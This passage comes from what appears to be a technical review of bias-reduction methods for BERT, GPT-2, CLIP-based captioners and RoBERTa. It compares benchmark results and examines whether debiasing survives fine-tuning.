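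| Captions by | Edit | Wrong gender | Difference between men and women | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-CAP | None | 2.10% | 2.20 points | 34.6 |
| CLIP-CAP | SFID | 2.07% | 2.16 points | 32.1 |
| CLIP-CAP | CLIP-clip | 2.00% | 3.73 points | 32.3 |
| BLIP | None | 1.15% | 1.72 points | 24.0 |
| BLIP | SFID | 0.92% | 1.37 points | 23.4 |

SFID clearly reduced the quality of CLIP-CAP's captions and did not measurably reduce their errors. The improvement on BLIP is well within the standard deviations. A possible explanation is that GPT-2 can still detect gender in the edited embeddings, as Zhao and colleagues' linear probes could.

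### Older language models and other attributes

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) also found uneven results in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, the most thorough early comparison of methods for language models. They fitted INLP, SentenceDebias and three other methods separately for gender, race and religion, and tested them on BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT. These models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

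They used three tests. SEAT measures associations between sentence representations, and zero is neutral. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often the model finds a stereotypical sentence more likely than an alternative, and 50% is neutral. These are the results for BERT:

| Attribute | Test | No edit | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | SEAT | 0.620 | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Gender | StereoSet | 60.3% | 57.3% | 59.4% |
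| Gender | CrowS-Pairs | 57.3% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Race | SEAT | 0.620 | 0.639 | 0.612 |
| Race | StereoSet | 57.0% | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Race | CrowS-Pairs | 62.3% | 68.0% | 62.7% |
| Religion | SEAT | 0.492 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| Religion | StereoSet | 59.7% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Religion | CrowS-Pairs | 62.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% |

Both methods worked for gender on all three tests, but for race they had almost no effect or made the bias worse. This may be because English marks gender with pairs such as "he" and "she", which make it easy to build examples. Race and religion have no such pairs that are common in ordinary text.

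On GPT-2, the test of representations and the tests of behaviour gave different results. SEAT showed no significant gender bias in the unedited model, yet the model preferred the stereotypical answer in 62.7% of StereoSet's gender examples. INLP barely changed the SEAT score, from 0.113 to 0.119, but lowered the StereoSet figure to 60.2%. SEAT alone would therefore have revealed neither the original bias nor its reduction.

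Behavioural tests can mislead too, since a model that picks sentences at random gets a perfect score of 50%. SentenceDebias brought GPT-2's StereoSet score for gender down to 56.1%, the best result of any method, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 30 to 65. For religion on CrowS-Pairs, the same method moved GPT-2's score from 62.9% to 35.2%, well below the neutral 50%, although that test has only 105 examples.

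The strongest method overall was Self-Debias, which changes word probabilities but not the model's representations. It therefore does not help classifiers built on those representations.

Meade and colleagues then fine-tuned the gender-edited models, training them further on particular tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, INLP lowered BERT's average from 77.7 to 76.8, and SentenceDebias left it at 77.8. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn whatever useful information an edit removed. If so, the model could also relearn gender, but they did not measure bias after fine-tuning.

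### Does debiasing survive further training?

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning makes the resulting classifier fairer. It did little on the two classification tasks they studied. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining differences. The original model still mattered, though, since changing only how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not help if the model had been pre-trained.

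Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT and reached similar conclusions. The tasks were predicting occupations from the web biographies and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. They either added random noise to BERT's word embeddings or started from an untrained network, and neither had much effect on the pattern of bias after fine-tuning.

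For the biographies, they also fitted a regression that predicts the bias of the final classifier:

log(recall for women / recall for men) = β₀ + β₁ · (bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ · (share of women in the data)

The first predictor is how strongly BERT associates an occupation with "she" rather than "he" in template sentences, and the second is the share of biographies in that occupation that use "she". The second had the larger coefficient, so the training data explained more than BERT's earlier associations did. Like the GPT-2 results, this is a reason not to use scores for representations to predict how a finished classifier will behave.

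Balancing the data by equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation did not reduce bias in pre-trained BERT, because other words still indicated gender. Deleting the 75 words whose BERT embeddings were closest to those of "he" or "she" did reduce it.

Baksi and colleagues infer that SentenceDebias would also do little to reduce bias after fine-tuning. But they did not test SentenceDebias, and random noise is a poor substitute for an edit aimed at gender.

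Salman, Jain and colleagues found that an image model's biases from pre-training can persist when it is adapted to a new task, even if the new dataset has been explicitly debiased. This happened with standard pre-training datasets such as ImageNet. Steed and colleagues' work on pre-training also found that changing the new data was not always enough to remove bias.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) report the main positive result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on one task while reducing its bias, then fine-tuned it on another dataset without further bias reduction. In the main experiment, both datasets contained hate speech, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. A typical error was flagging a harmless sentence such as "I am a Muslim" as hate speech.

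The scores below add up, over a list of groups, how far the rate of such false alarms for each group differs from the overall rate. Lower is better:

| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 11.5 ± 5.1 |
| Other dataset first, bias not reduced | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 8.3 ± 2.5 |
| Other dataset first, bias reduced | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 6.9 ± 1.1 |
| Final task only, bias reduced there | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.4 |

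Jin and colleagues conclude that the benefits of early debiasing carry over. However, most of the improvement in this table came from first training on another hate-speech dataset, with or without debiasing. Reducing bias in that first stage accounted for 1.8 points of the 7.8-point improvement on Gab and 1.4 of the 4.7 on Stormfront, and both differences are within the noise. The evidence is stronger when both stages used posts from Gab. In that case, reducing bias in the first stage lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0, with standard deviations of about 2 and 1.

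The benefits did not carry over to a very different task. Jin and colleagues reduced gender bias while training a model to predict occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The model's performance on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences differed by 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 when the occupation training did not include debiasing. But the difference was only 8.0 for a model trained on the pronoun task alone, so skipping the occupation training would have left less bias. Reducing several biases at once was also unstable, and one version produced a usable pronoun model in only one of six runs.

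Keeping the encoder fixed during the second stage did not reliably preserve the benefit either. It lowered the score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8 but raised it on Stormfront from 6.9 to 8.2, and it made both classifiers less accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with a fixed encoder can adapt less to the new task and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

None of this directly tests a projection, because Jin and colleagues used training penalties and an adversary, which change the encoder's weights. To explain why the effect lasted, they show that the debiased model's predictions depended little on group names and that early fine-tuning barely changed this. A projection added after the encoder leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so if someone later fine-tunes the encoder without the projection, the original gender information is immediately available again. If the projection stays,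 fine-tuning can still shift gender information into the remaining directions.

Zhao et al. and Lian et al. kept their models frozen, so they did not test whether an edit to CLIP would survive fine-tuning. The LEACE experiment on biographies gives some reason to doubt that it would, because refitting only the final classifier undid most of the gain in fairness.
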